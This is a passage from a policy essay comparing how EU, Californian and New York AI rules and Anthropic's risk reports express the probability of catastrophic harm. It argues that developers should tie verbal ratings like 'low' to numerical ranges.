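The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring a probability. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each "systemic risk", the code's term for the gravest dangers. The estimate may be qualitative, and they may express it as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The code's examples run from a single word, such as "moderate", to a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

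The code deals with uncertainty mainly by requiring a safety margin. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for the limits of their tests and for improvements in the model after testing. This is sensible engineering practice and should make decisions more cautious, but assessors still need to tell readers how unsure they are, as August's "low" shows.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition sets numerical thresholds for the harm but uses only a verbal hedge for its probability, and the law doesn't require developers to replace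 that hedge with a figure.

In its risk reports, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it deals with the legal thresholds in separate documents. A reader who knows the Californian definition could easily assume, wrongly, that "very low" covers an accident that kills 60 people. The chance of such an accident is presumably higher.

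SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This may unintentionally discourage developers from publishing numerical estimates. A prosecutor could compare a published "0.01 per cent" with an internal estimate of 1 per cent, whereas it would be hard to prove that "low" was false. The exception ought to protect an honest estimate, but a cautious lawyer would probably still prefer "low" to a number.

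Like the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety frameworks and prompt reports of serious incidents, but not a probability or an interval. Under all three sets of rules, a developer can describe its tests in great detail without stating what chance of catastrophe it thinks remains. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, compare a reactor's mean estimated risk with a numerical goal.

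### The case for words and the case for numbers

In a passage that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic explains that it doesn't use numbers, at least for automated research, because the probabilities are difficult to assess and "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". This is believable, since the company has many researchers assessing something that has never happened, and a single percentage would suggest an agreement that doesn't exist.

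Disagreement among a company's staff is a better argument against publishing a point estimate than against publishing an interval. If half the staff think a risk is 0.01 per cent and the other half think it is 1 per cent, the company can publish both figures. All of them might accept "very low", but only because each person can read their own number into it. Publishing the spread may make the company less credible, since readers tend to find sources less credible when experts conflict. But withholding it doesn't remove the disagreement, which readers may need to know about more than they need the average.

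Thezvi argues that without strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium", the conclusion will inevitably rest on impressions, and would personally lean towards "medium" for misalignment. It is impossible to say how far this differs from Anthropic's "low", because the two might disagree about the evidence, or might hold much the same probability and draw the line between the words in different places. Thezvi also praises Anthropic for disclosing a good deal that it didn't have to.

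The lack of a scale also makes the company's statements hard to compare. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports a warning to investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and mentions the estimate of more than 10 per cent by Hubinger, one of Anthropic's researchers. Neither necessarily conflicts with the August rating of "low". That rating is for models Anthropic already had, while Hubinger's estimate is for all AI over the next decade, and a prospectus lists what could go wrong, however unlikely. But checking that the three are consistent would require a number, a period and an event for each, and only Hubinger supplied anything like that.

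Using numbers would not make the assessments independent, because a company that wants to release a model has a motive to choose a low figure as well as a mild word. Outsiders couldn't test a claim of 0.01 per cent against events for a very long time, but they could check whether it followed from the factors and whether it rose after bad news.

A developer that isn't ready to publish an estimate could start by defining its words. For instance, "very low" could mean a chance below 1 in 10,000 over the next year, and "low" a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 over the same period. Its staff would only have to agree on which range the risk falls in, not on a specific likelihood, and they already have to do that when they choose the word.
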